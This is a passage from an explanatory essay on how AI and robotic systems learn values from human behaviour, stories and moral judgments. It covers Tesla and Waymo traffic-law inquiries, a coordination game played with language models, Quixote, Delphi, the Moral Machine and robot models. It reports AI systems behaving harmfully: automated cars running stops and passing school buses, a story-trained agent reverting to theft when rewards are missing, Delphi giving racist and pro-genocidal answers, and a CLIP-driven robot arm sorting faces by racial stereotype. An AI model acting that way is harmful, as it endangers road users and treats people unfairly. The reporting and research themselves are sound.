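The two kinds of rolling stop would have looked the same to an onlooker, but correcting them required very different work. In 2022 the behaviour was a written rule with a name, a speed limit and a list of conditions, so regulators could discuss it with Tesla and programmers could switch it off. Version 12 had no such rule to remove. If it rolled through stops because human drivers do, Tesla had to change the network's training data and then test whether the change had worked at every kind of junction.

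Written rules did not guarantee lawful driving either. In February 2023, before version 12, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD software, partly because a car might go straight from a turn-only lane or not come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

### What the regulators' records show

Both Tesla and Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, were under investigation for traffic violations in late 2026.

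| Inquiry | Concern | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA on Tesla's FSD, opened October 2025 | Running red lights, entering the wrong lane | Apparently still a preliminary evaluation |
| NHTSA on Tesla's robotaxis, opened October 2026 | Speeding in school zones | NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate |
| NHTSA on Waymo, opened October 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | NHTSA replaced it in November 2026 with an inquiry into whether the recall worked |
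| National Transportation Safety Board on Waymo | Passing school buses in Austin, Texas | Open |

The first of these covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened it, lists 58 incidents, 14 of which involved a crash or fire, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light. Some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. By December 2025 the agency had received 62 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), and it asked Tesla for detailed records of each incident. There is no public sign that it has since closed the inquiry or moved it to the next stage. Carrier Management (2026) reported in May that NHTSA had four active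 investigations into FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

These records are poor evidence about imitation. The inquiry covers versions of FSD from before and after the change to version 12, and the published summary doesn't give the miles driven, so it can't show whether FSD breaks the law more often than people do. Imitation would explain rolling through stop signs, because people do that, but it is a weaker explanation for turning into oncoming traffic, which people hardly ever do. That error looks more like a failure to recognise the lane, or an imitator's mistake in a situation that its examples did not cover.

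Individual cases reported in the press have similar limits. In August 2026 a motoring journalist's Tesla slowed at a railway crossing with flashing lights, then tried to cross in front of a train until the driver braked. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, notes that the car had the newest version of FSD and that this was at least the third such case that year. The dashcam footage is persuasive, but it doesn't show why the car moved. In a worse case, a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey in July 2025 and killed the driver of another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on, but not whether it was FSD or Autopilot, so the crash can't be attributed to the network that learned from drivers.

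The inquiry into Tesla's robotaxis is at an earlier stage. It began with a petition about roughly 1,000 vehicles, and the evidence is three videos from social media and four incidents in NHTSA's own tally, none of them a crash. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). People often speed near schools, so a system that imitates them might well learn to do the same, but nobody has yet established that imitation is the cause, or even that the cars speed regularly.

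Waymo's case is more instructive because the company explained what went wrong. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces this to a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and moved off to get out of its way.

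So the norm of getting out of the way, which most people would be glad for a car to follow, overrode a rule that protects children. According to Waymo, the cause was not that the cars had copied drivers who illegally pass buses. Waymo changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a bus. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That is a reasonable way to judge the size of a risk, but a high rate among people would not have made illegal passing acceptable for the cars.

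The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and it had updated every car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles after finding that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, as Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

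The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while nearly twelve months passed between the end of the update and the new inquiry. If the count covers that whole period, most incidents would fall after the update even if it had cut the rate of incidents by 80%, since twelve months at a fifth of the old rate produce more incidents than two months at the full rate. But the update clearly did not fully solve the problem. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is still looking into an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and others like it.

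### When obeying the rules surprises people

There is a reasonable argument that regulators were wrong to ask Tesla to make its cars stop fully at stop signs. If 199 drivers in 200 roll through, the driver behind expects the car in front to roll. A car that stops fully obeys the law but surprises the driver behind, who may run into it. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that obeying traffic rules isn't enough for good coordination, and that pedestrians who meet a car without social norms may become unsure of what it will do. Some will then hang back and others will push forward, which makes an ordinary crossing more dangerous. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, reports that American safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that bend the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

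As with the drivers who push in from side streets, the data here show only what other people expect, and the duty to avoid collisions does not come from the data.

The argument is weaker for stop signs, though. It gives no reason to roll through when nobody is behind, and the car can check whether anybody is. When somebody is behind, the car can give them more warning by braking earlier and more gently, and still stop. A full stop also protects people whose expectations hardly appear in the data, such as a child on a bicycle hidden by a hedge. The argument is much better where the law allows a choice, such as how large a gap to leave or who should go first when a car and a pedestrian reach the same point together.

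### A game about who goes first

Yang and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied this last question in July 2026. They had 96 adults play a game in groups of three. In each round, one player controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, both heading for the same spot, while the third played against a simple program. Players could only speed up or slow down, and they did not know who their opponent was. A round lasted about six seconds. The 3,456 recorded encounters were all between two people.

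Each player began a round with 50 points and lost some for time spent changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50. A collision reset both players' points to zero, then took 100 from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. A nearly perfect encounter therefore left the pair with almost 150 points between them, and a collision left them with −250. The researchers compared the high-scoring encounters with the rest and found three principles.

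One is that the outcome should become predictable early. The researchers trained a network to estimate, at each moment, the probability that the pedestrian would cross first, that the vehicle would, or that they would collide. They then measured the uncertainty as

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the three probabilities. If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is about 1.58. If the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, h is about 0.54. In good encounters it fell quickly, and in collisions it stayed high until near the end.

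Another principle, which the researchers call value alignment, is that one player should press ahead while the other gives way. They gave each player an angle from 0° (caring only about oneself) to 90° (caring only about the other). In good encounters, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, for example 20° and 70°. The sum was lower when both players pushed ahead and higher when both held back. The angle doesn't directly measure what players value, because the researchers calculated it entirely from how far and how fast the two had travelled. For example, a player who slowed down because a finger slipped would count as generous.

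The last principle is advantage awareness, which means that the player with the better position or speed should usually go first.

Yang and colleagues then tested five large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, by letting each take over briefly from a player in the recordings. When the models received only a description of the game, three of them made collisions more likely than people did, but they didn't get across first any more often. Adding the three principles to their instructions improved all five. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions that one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made under different instructions. These programs played against people.

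The program with the three principles had a combined score nearly four times that of the program with only the description, and 43% above that of human pairs. The table sets the best score at 100.

| Who played | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Program with the three principles, and a person | 100 |
| Program with an instruction to put avoiding collisions first, and a person | 89 |
| Two people | 70 |
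| Program with an instruction to work out the other player's intention first, and a person | 66 |
| Program with only a description of the game, and a person | Just over 25 |

The fourfold improvement mostly reflects how badly the basic program played. A program simply told to be careful already beat human pairs by about 28%, and the three principles extracted from 3,456 encounters added another 12% to that. This gain is real but much smaller than the headline figures suggest. People who played against the program given the principles also scored higher than those who faced any other program.

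The human pairs may also have been easy to outperform. Yang and colleagues paid participants according to their final ranking, which gave players a reason to beat each other rather than maximise their shared score.

The study's results on imitation are the most useful for judging Tesla's method. The researchers trained four programs to copy the human players directly, using different selections of encounters, and had all the programs play each other. None of the imitators did as well as the program with the three principles. The one that had learned only from the best encounters did worse than the three that had also seen poorer ones. Yang and colleagues think it never learned how to recover when coordination began to fail, much like the driving-game program that had seen only competent laps. Tesla's graders ran the same risk by keeping only clips of situations that people had handled well.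 The risk depends on whether they counted calm escapes from trouble as good handling, because an imitator needs to see those.

Advantage awareness made little difference when the models played against recordings of people, but it mattered a lot when a program played against a copy of itself. Two identical cars that arrive together need some difference between them to settle which goes first. Otherwise, both will go or both will wait. This could become important as robotaxis meet each other more often.

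Unlike people on a real street, the players pressed keys, could not wave or make eye contact, and risked only points. More importantly, although the data supplied the details of good coordination, the experimenters' scoring rule determined which encounters counted as good, and so which principles the researchers found. If they had given a bonus for letting the pedestrian cross first, different encounters among the same 3,456 recordings would have counted as good.

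One troubling detail is that the vehicle was more likely to go first even when neither side had the better position or speed, probably because a collision was worse for the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues treat respect for this advantage as part of successful coordination, and it does prevent collisions in the game. On a real street, it would mean that pedestrians give way to cars because they have more to lose, even though the law requires cars to give way at many pedestrian crossings.

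## Are stories and moral judgments better training data?

Stories and moral judgments often include people's opinions of behaviour, but a recording of a car rolling through a stop sign doesn't include anyone's opinion of the driver. Russell wanted machines to learn from people's attitudes as well as their actions. Researchers have tried using both stories and moral judgments as training data, with mixed results.

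### Turning stories into rewards

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, hoped that stories could teach machines how to behave in society. Their 2016 paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. A robot rewarded only for speed would rob the pharmacy, because that is the fastest way. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, instead rewards the robot for doing what people in stories do, such as waiting in line and paying.

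Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested Quixote on 60 short stories in which online workers described how they thought a bank robbery would go. Quixote first groups sentences with similar meanings into events, discards sentences that fit no group, and works out the orders in which the events can happen. It then compares the wording of each event with the names of the actions in a simulated bank, and drops events that match nothing. The remaining plots form a tree, in which each path from the root is one way the story can go. An action that moves the plot along a branch earns 2 points, multiplied by how closely the action matches the event. Every other action loses 1 point. The program also tracks its place in the tree, so it can't keep collecting points by walking in and out of the bank.

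Without the stories, a program rewarded when the robber left with the money had him open the cash register, take the cash and walk out, ignoring everyone, whereas the program given the stories acted out a sequence of events that matched one of the plots. When Harrison and Riedl let Quixote match events to actions too loosely, the robber earned points for showing the teller his gun at many moments in the plot, including the one where he only sees her.

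Quixote can learn from stories how a robbery usually goes, but this is poor evidence that stories teach values, because the method doesn't check whether the writers approve of what happens. Georgia Tech says Quixote earns rewards for acting like a story's protagonist rather than its antagonist, but the protagonist of the robbery stories is the robber.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the pharmacy example with 213 stories they wrote themselves. The agent learned to get a prescription, withdraw money from the bank, buy the drugs and go home. People watched replays of this agent and of one rewarded only for bringing the drugs home. They found the story-trained agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons and less humanlike in 20. The data reflected approval only because the researchers wrote stories about acceptable behaviour.

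The good behaviour was also fragile. Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the story tree, as might happen if Quixote failed to match an event to an action. Most removals did no harm, but the agent went back to stealing when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either of the two drugs.

A simplified version of the scoring shows why. Suppose buying takes two actions, asking and paying, while stealing takes one, and each unrewarded action loses the agent 1 point. If paying earns 10 points, buying is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and stealing is worth −1. If the paying event is missing, buying is worth −2, so the agent steals. It had learned only that buying scored higher, not that stealing was wrong. This is a serious weakness in a method that relies on stories, since a mother describing her trip to the pharmacy may well not mention that she paid.

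Riedl said that an AI has to adopt the values of "a particular society", and did not claim that Quixote would learn universal ones. The researchers, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?*, accepted that it may be impossible to prevent all harm to people, but they expected a machine trained on a culture's stories to avoid "psychotic-appearing behavior" in all but extreme circumstances. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a later project that Riedl worked on, rewards a game character for making its surroundings resemble those in an example story.

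### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, avoids some of these problems because it shows readers whom to imitate, as Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always badly. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They used half of the sentences to train several programs to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable, and the other half to test them.

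The best program, which used Google's language model BERT, agreed with the comic 90.8% of the time, compared with about 82% for twenty people who tried the same task. The test measures agreement with the comic's writers, and the program had trained on hundreds of their sentences, so its higher score doesn't show that it was a better judge of conduct.

Frazier and colleagues ran a more useful test by having the programs judge behaviour in other stories, with no further training. They used sentences from *Plotto*, a 1920s book of plot ideas for writers, and from fans' summaries of science fiction. American workers had labelled the sentences, and the researchers had dropped those on which the workers disagreed too much. The best scores were 74% on *Plotto* and 73% on science fiction, but they came from different programs. BERT, which did best on *Plotto*, scored 65% on science fiction, and the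 program that did best on science fiction scored 54% on *Plotto*.

The detailed results imply that about three-quarters of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would also have scored about 74%. The BERT program still identified the rarer kind of sentence better than chance, so some of what it had learned carried over. With extra training on each new set of stories, the best programs reached 84% and 87%.

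In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the BERT program trained on the comic to guide agents in three text games. Each agent earned points for completing a task. The program scored how acceptable an action was from a sentence describing it. Some agents had their points multiplied by this score. Another kept its points unchanged but used the scores to re-rank its options before choosing, a method called policy shaping.

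In a game about a superhero, the quickest way to stop a bank robbery involved beating an informant and shooting the robbers. An agent without the classifier usually did this. The agents whose points depended on the classifier almost always took a longer, peaceful route, and the policy-shaping agent took it more than half the time. In a game about a post office, each time the agent helped someone, it lost a chance to earn points for stamping a form. Only the policy-shaping agent helped people much in that game, and it earned about 40% of the best score. Behaving well therefore meant giving up points, and how many the agent gave up depended on how the researchers combined the two signals.

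However, averaged over several wordings, the classifier itself rated shooting the robbers as slightly more acceptable than persuading them to surrender, and walking south as less acceptable than either. This makes it hard to say how far the peaceful route reflected anything the classifier had learned about violence. The agent's behaviour also depended on how the actions were worded. Al Nahian and colleagues had workers write three descriptions of each action, and with one of the three sets, an agent that otherwise strongly preferred the peaceful route mixed peaceful and violent actions.

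Frazier and colleagues say their programs learned Western, and specifically American, norms, and that training on another culture's stories could teach programs different ones. They also warn that anyone could swap the labels and train a program to prefer what Goofus does. They left out strips from before 1995 because social conventions had changed so much since the comic began.

### Votes on whom a car should save

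Researchers who ask people for moral judgments don't have to infer from a story which actions people approve of. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers launched in 2016, collected more of these judgments than any earlier project. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

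Visitors generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for people over pets was weaker in a group that included much of Latin America. A single worldwide answer would hide both differences.

Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the answers of about 1.3 million visitors to build a program that could decide new cases. The program describes each outcome by a list of features, such as how many people die and whether they were crossing legally. It then gives each voter a list of weights for those features. The probability that a voter prefers outcome A to outcome B is

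P(A over B) = Φ(w · (x_A − x_B))

Here w is the voter's list of weights, and x_A and x_B are the features of the two outcomes. The dot means multiplying each difference in features by its weight and adding up the results. Φ turns the total into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and larger totals approach 100%. For a new case, the program averages all the voters' weights and picks the outcome that scores highest.

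This can give a different result from majority rule. Suppose nine voters lean slightly towards A, each with a total of 0.2, so each would choose A about 58% of the time. A tenth voter has a total of −3 and almost always chooses B. The average is (9 × 0.2 − 3) / 10 = −0.12, so the program picks B, although A would get about 52% of the votes. The tenth voter's large weights show that they choose very consistently, perhaps because they care deeply or because they follow a simple rule without thinking about it.

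If all ten voters were equally consistent, the nine would win and the tenth would have no effect. Neither result is obviously fair. Political theorists have argued for centuries about when a determined minority should prevail, and averaging the weights decides the question without anyone having to justify the answer.

The average also depends on who visited the website. Visitors were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, male and college-educated. Researchers could correct for this by giving some answers more weight, but they would first have to decide whether to count people equally, countries equally, or only the people who live where the car will drive. For a car in Mexico City, the last option seems best, although it would leave out people visiting the city from abroad, whom the car could also hit.

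### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model that judges everyday behaviour described in a few words. Its training data consisted of 1.7 million moral judgments from online workers, compiled from earlier datasets. Delphi can be surprisingly sensitive to context. It judges killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong.

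On new examples from the same collection, Delphi's judgments matched the human labels 92.8% of the time. Those of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, matched 60.2% of the time. Unsurprisingly, the comparison supports training on moral judgments if the aim is to predict such judgments.

The public soon found worse failures than one might expect from the 7.2% error rate. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors to its website also got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the site added a disclaimer. Delphi could still have a high average score because its test set was drawn from the training collection, while the visitors were looking for mistakes. Delphi also struggled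 with unlawful acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Jiang and colleagues' own example, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, made the fullest case against Delphi, partly by criticising its data. All the datasets behind Delphi drew at least partly on Reddit, a discussion site whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. In the datasets that give details of the workers who labelled them, these workers were overwhelmingly white and American. The judgments were also not all moral ones. Delphi's answer that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, for example, is true but is medical advice.

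Better data could fix much of this, but Talat and colleagues raise two objections that better data would not answer. One is that Delphi's predictions work as prescriptions, although Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. This seems only half right about the website, because Delphi could have phrased its answers as predictions, such as "Most Americans would call this rude." The objection is much stronger for a robot that acts on the prediction, because rephrasing the prediction would not change what the robot does.

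Their other objection is that an average of existing opinions can't replace the debate through which people revise their norms. Researchers could retrain a model like Delphi whenever opinion changes, but it would always follow the change, and it might also slow the change if many people relied on its answers.

Delphi's treatment of minorities depends on how researchers combine answers. Talat and colleagues report that three workers assessed each judgment and the majority decided. Suppose 30% of people think it rude to wear shoes in someone else's house. If three people chosen at random vote on it, at least two will call it rude with probability

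3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

So a view that 30% of people hold would win only about 22% of such votes, and a view that 10% hold would win about 3%. A program trained on the results and designed to give its most likely answer would always answer that shoes are fine. A robot that relied on it would wear muddy boots on the carpet in every house, including the 30% where people mind.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Researchers could keep every worker's answer and train the program to predict that 30% of people would object. They could also record where the workers live and predict each group's answers separately, which would help if the people who object to shoes mostly live in the same places. The robot would then have to identify its household's group, and a household can disagree with its neighbours. Keeping the disagreement is still better than deleting it, because a robot can't account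 for objections that are missing from its data.

Jiang and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of the paper, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed finding patterns in people's considered moral judgments about particular cases. He later added that we must sometimes reject widely held beliefs when they conflict with justice. On this view, ethics has to "work from both ends", using both judgments about cases and principles of justice, and Delphi, which starts from the judgments, is only a first step. Jiang and colleagues also argue that machines already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, so leaving them without moral training is not a neutral choice.

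This is a reasonable defence of the research, and the second argument has become stronger as people use AI more. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, point out that millions of people already use systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions. But the appeal to Rawls is a large concession, because if people must correct Delphi's verdicts from above, verdicts alone are not enough.

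### Judging facts and judging violations

If a household or a society has agreed on a rule, a robot might need only facts to apply it, because it can check whether the rule's conditions hold. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using four invented rules. Each rule had three conditions, and meeting any one of them counted as a violation.

| Setting | Conditions that break the rule | Average gap between the two kinds of label |
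|---|---|---|
| Clothes at an office or school | Shows a lot of skin; has text or pictures; includes short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
| School meals | High in sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; poorly groomed; looks aggressive | About 20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative about race, religion or similar characteristics; threatening; obscene | About 10 points |

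Balagopalan and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each setting. For every item, 20 people answered three factual questions, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if the person answered yes to any of them. Another 20 people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and gave their reasons. Each method produced 40,000 labels per setting.

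The paper calls the first kind of label "descriptive", using the word more narrowly than is usual in this subject. These labels are people's answers to factual questions about a picture or a comment, not records of how anyone behaved, so the experiment doesn't compare learning from behaviour with learning from judgments.

Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10 to 20 percentage points on average, ignoring direction. In most cases, people were less likely to say that, for example, a dog broke the rule than to say it had a feature the rule forbids. With opposite differences cancelling out, the average gap was under 8 points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

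Combining three questions may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. If people wrongly say yes to each question 5% of the time, they will wrongly say yes to at least one of the three 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the time. But people who had seen the rule were also less likely to report the individual features, for 11 of the 12 features in the study.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The difference remained when they told the first group the purpose of the judgments, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. It also did not matter whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the facts, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

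The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than misdescribing a photograph. Suppose wrongly finding a violation does harm C and missing a real one does harm M. Someone who wants to minimise the expected harm should find a violation only if its probability is above C / (C + M). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 75% if a false accusation is three times as bad. With the 75% threshold, a person who is 60% sure that a dog is large would tick "large" on a factual form but let the dog stay. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment did not test it directly.

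The researchers then trained programs on each kind of label and compared both with people's direct verdicts. Programs trained on the factual labels were less accurate in every setting and reported too many violations. Using the factual labels did as much damage as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the direct verdicts, or throwing away 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

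This is good evidence that a system meant to reproduce verdicts should be trained on verdicts. The choice matters most when a rule's conditions are vague. Hardly anyone would disagree about whether there is a cat in the oven, but a robot that enforced the parents' rule against unhealthy food might refuse to serve meals they would allow. The size of the effect outside the experiment is uncertain, because the researchers chose items that could arguably break a rule, and all the labellers were online workers in the United States or Canada.

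The experiment also doesn't show that the direct verdicts are better. Balagopalan and colleagues treat them as the correct answers because the programs are supposed to judge as people do. They leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first. Leniency towards a dog's owner could be mercy or favouritism. For rules about fire or poison, a household might prefer the robot that is too strict.

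### What recent models score

Recent programs do well on tests of this kind, at least when they judge short descriptions. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, used the comic again and reached 94% on sentences alone with another version of BERT. A program trained to tell positive from negative language scored 62%, so the task takes more than spotting cheerful words. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by 2026 standards. Since such a small model already scores 94%, the test leaves little room to show whether a newer one is a better judge.

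Naming the principle at stake is harder than saying which boy is behaving well. Al Nahian and colleagues asked three workers to choose from a list of 27 principles for each of 400 examples, and the workers agreed only moderately. The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. In a check of 100 examples, reviewers accepted at least one of the model's two suggested principles 93% of the time, and both 61%. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers saw the suggestions before deciding.

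Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. They found that the tests mostly measure whether a model matches human judgments on carefully prepared scenarios, and warned that this may not capture the moral reasoning a model needs in real use. A model could give the usual verdict on lying without noticing the fact that makes a particular lie kind or cruel.

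Written scenarios are also easier to judge because whoever writes "he takes the last biscuit without asking" has already picked out the facts that matter. A household robot has to find them in its camera images. On the part of the comic that included pictures, Al Nahian and colleagues' best program scored 72% from the pictures alone, 73% from the text alone and 77% from both. The test was small, so the gain from combining them amounts to about six examples.

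## What values do robots take from large pretrained models?

Many robots built in 2026 start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text and images. Because the model has learned from what millions of people wrote about cats, ovens and neighbours, the robots' makers don't have to record a family's mornings or collect verdicts on everyday conduct, as the makers of Delphi did. Russell hoped for something close to this when he pointed out how much people have written and filmed about human actions. Such a robot probably wouldn't cook the cat, but it is harder to say what else it has learned.

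### A reasoning model and a control model

Many humanoid robots divide the work between two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). A reasoning model plans the steps of a task, and a control model turns each step into movements. The reasoning model is usually a vision-language model, which learns from images and text and can choose a robot's next action based on camera images. The control model is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into motor commands.

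Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses this design. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the version the laboratory released in July. If someone asks the robot to tidy a room, the reasoning model looks at the room, works out the steps and passes each one to the control model, such as putting the watering can in the green bin. The control model moves the legs, arms and fingers, while the reasoning model checks the result and tries again if a step fails. A task can take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

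The reasoning model makes most of the choices that involve values. If the robot finds an open diary on the floor, the reasoning model determines whether it closes the diary, leaves it alone or asks whose it is. The control model determines how firmly the robot grips the cover. This division isn't strict. Google builds its control models from Gemini, its general-purpose model, so they have also learned from human text and images.

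In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a newer control model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable so far. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate. A reasoning model ran the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The trial was only a proof of concept. Sorting brackets also hardly involves values, so the result is no evidence of how the same robot would treat the diary.

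### Where values can enter

A robot of this kind can acquire values, or something that works like them, at several stages.

| Stage | What shapes the robot's behaviour | Values that could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text and images from a great many people | Common opinions, associations and stereotypes |
| Later training on ratings | People's choices between possible answers | The raters' preferences, and those of the company that instructs them |
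| Later training on written principles | A list of principles, and answers that a model has revised to fit them | Whatever the people who wrote the list thought important |
| Training on demonstrations | Recordings of people guiding a robot through tasks | Habits such as handling cups gently |
| Instructions during use | A prompt from the manufacturer or owner | Rules for this robot or this household |
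| Fixed controls | Code that engineers write | Limits such as stopping when a person comes too close |

Only pretraining and demonstrations come close to the original proposal, in which a robot learns values from records of what people did. Even pretraining uses much more than those records, because text is also full of judgments and advice.

Developers can instead train a model on written principles about how it should behave. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a well-known version of this method. A language model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a further round, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, which replaces many of the human ratings. The model interprets the principles using concepts it learned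 in pretraining, even though the principles themselves don't come from observing behaviour. If a principle forbids "cruelty", for example, what counts as cruel will depend largely on how people have used the word.

Demonstrations probably contribute least to a robot's values. Parada reports that the smallest of the July models can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. That may be enough to teach the model how the new arms move, but 200 recordings of someone packing boxes show very little of what a family cares about.

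It is usually hard to tell which stage of training a preference came from. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth First, Care Second?* that the original training text can pass on cultural stereotypes, while training on human ratings can add the trainers' own values. Someone who tests only the finished model sees the combined result. To separate the effects of each stage, researchers would need to test the same model before and after it, which is difficult when a company releases only the last version.

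### Stereotypes and moral judgments in word statistics

Researchers found moral content in text statistics well before anyone connected large language models to robots. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, studied a program that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They measured whether the lists for certain words were closer to those for pleasant words, such as "love", or to those for unpleasant ones.

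Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons. But the program also placed typical European American names closer to pleasant words than typical African American names, and women's names closer to words about family than to words about careers. How strongly it associated an occupation with women closely matched the actual share of women in that occupation.

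So the same statistics contained a harmless preference, a racial prejudice and a fact about the labour market, and no one could tell from the numbers alone which was which.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) looked for moral judgments in *The Moral Choice Machine*. They turned whole sentences into lists of numbers and compared a question, such as "Should I kill people?", with two possible answers:

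score = cos(q, y) − cos(q, n)

Here q, y and n are the lists for the question, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not", respectively. The function cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. A positive score means the question is closer to "yes" than to "no". The researchers averaged the score over several phrasings of the question. Killing people scored badly but killing time did not, so the score reflected more than the word "kill".

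This result was striking because nobody had trained the program on moral verdicts. However, the score may partly measure how pleasant a phrase sounds rather than whether the action is right. The program's scores for the same actions also changed when the researchers trained it on books and news from different periods between 1510 and 2009. A robot that learned its morals from text would therefore learn those of the people and period that produced most of the text.

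### When a robot acts on a stereotype

An unfair association between words does more harm once a machine acts on it. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* with a simulated robot arm whose software included CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on images and captions from the internet. The researchers placed blocks with photographs of people's faces in front of the arm and gave it commands such as putting the doctor, the homemaker or the criminal into a brown box.

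A photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot had no good reason to pick anyone. It picked Black men as the "criminal" and Latino men as the "janitor" about 10% more often than it picked white men for each. When told to pick a doctor, it picked women less often than men. The researchers argued that a well-designed robot would have refused to look for a criminal.

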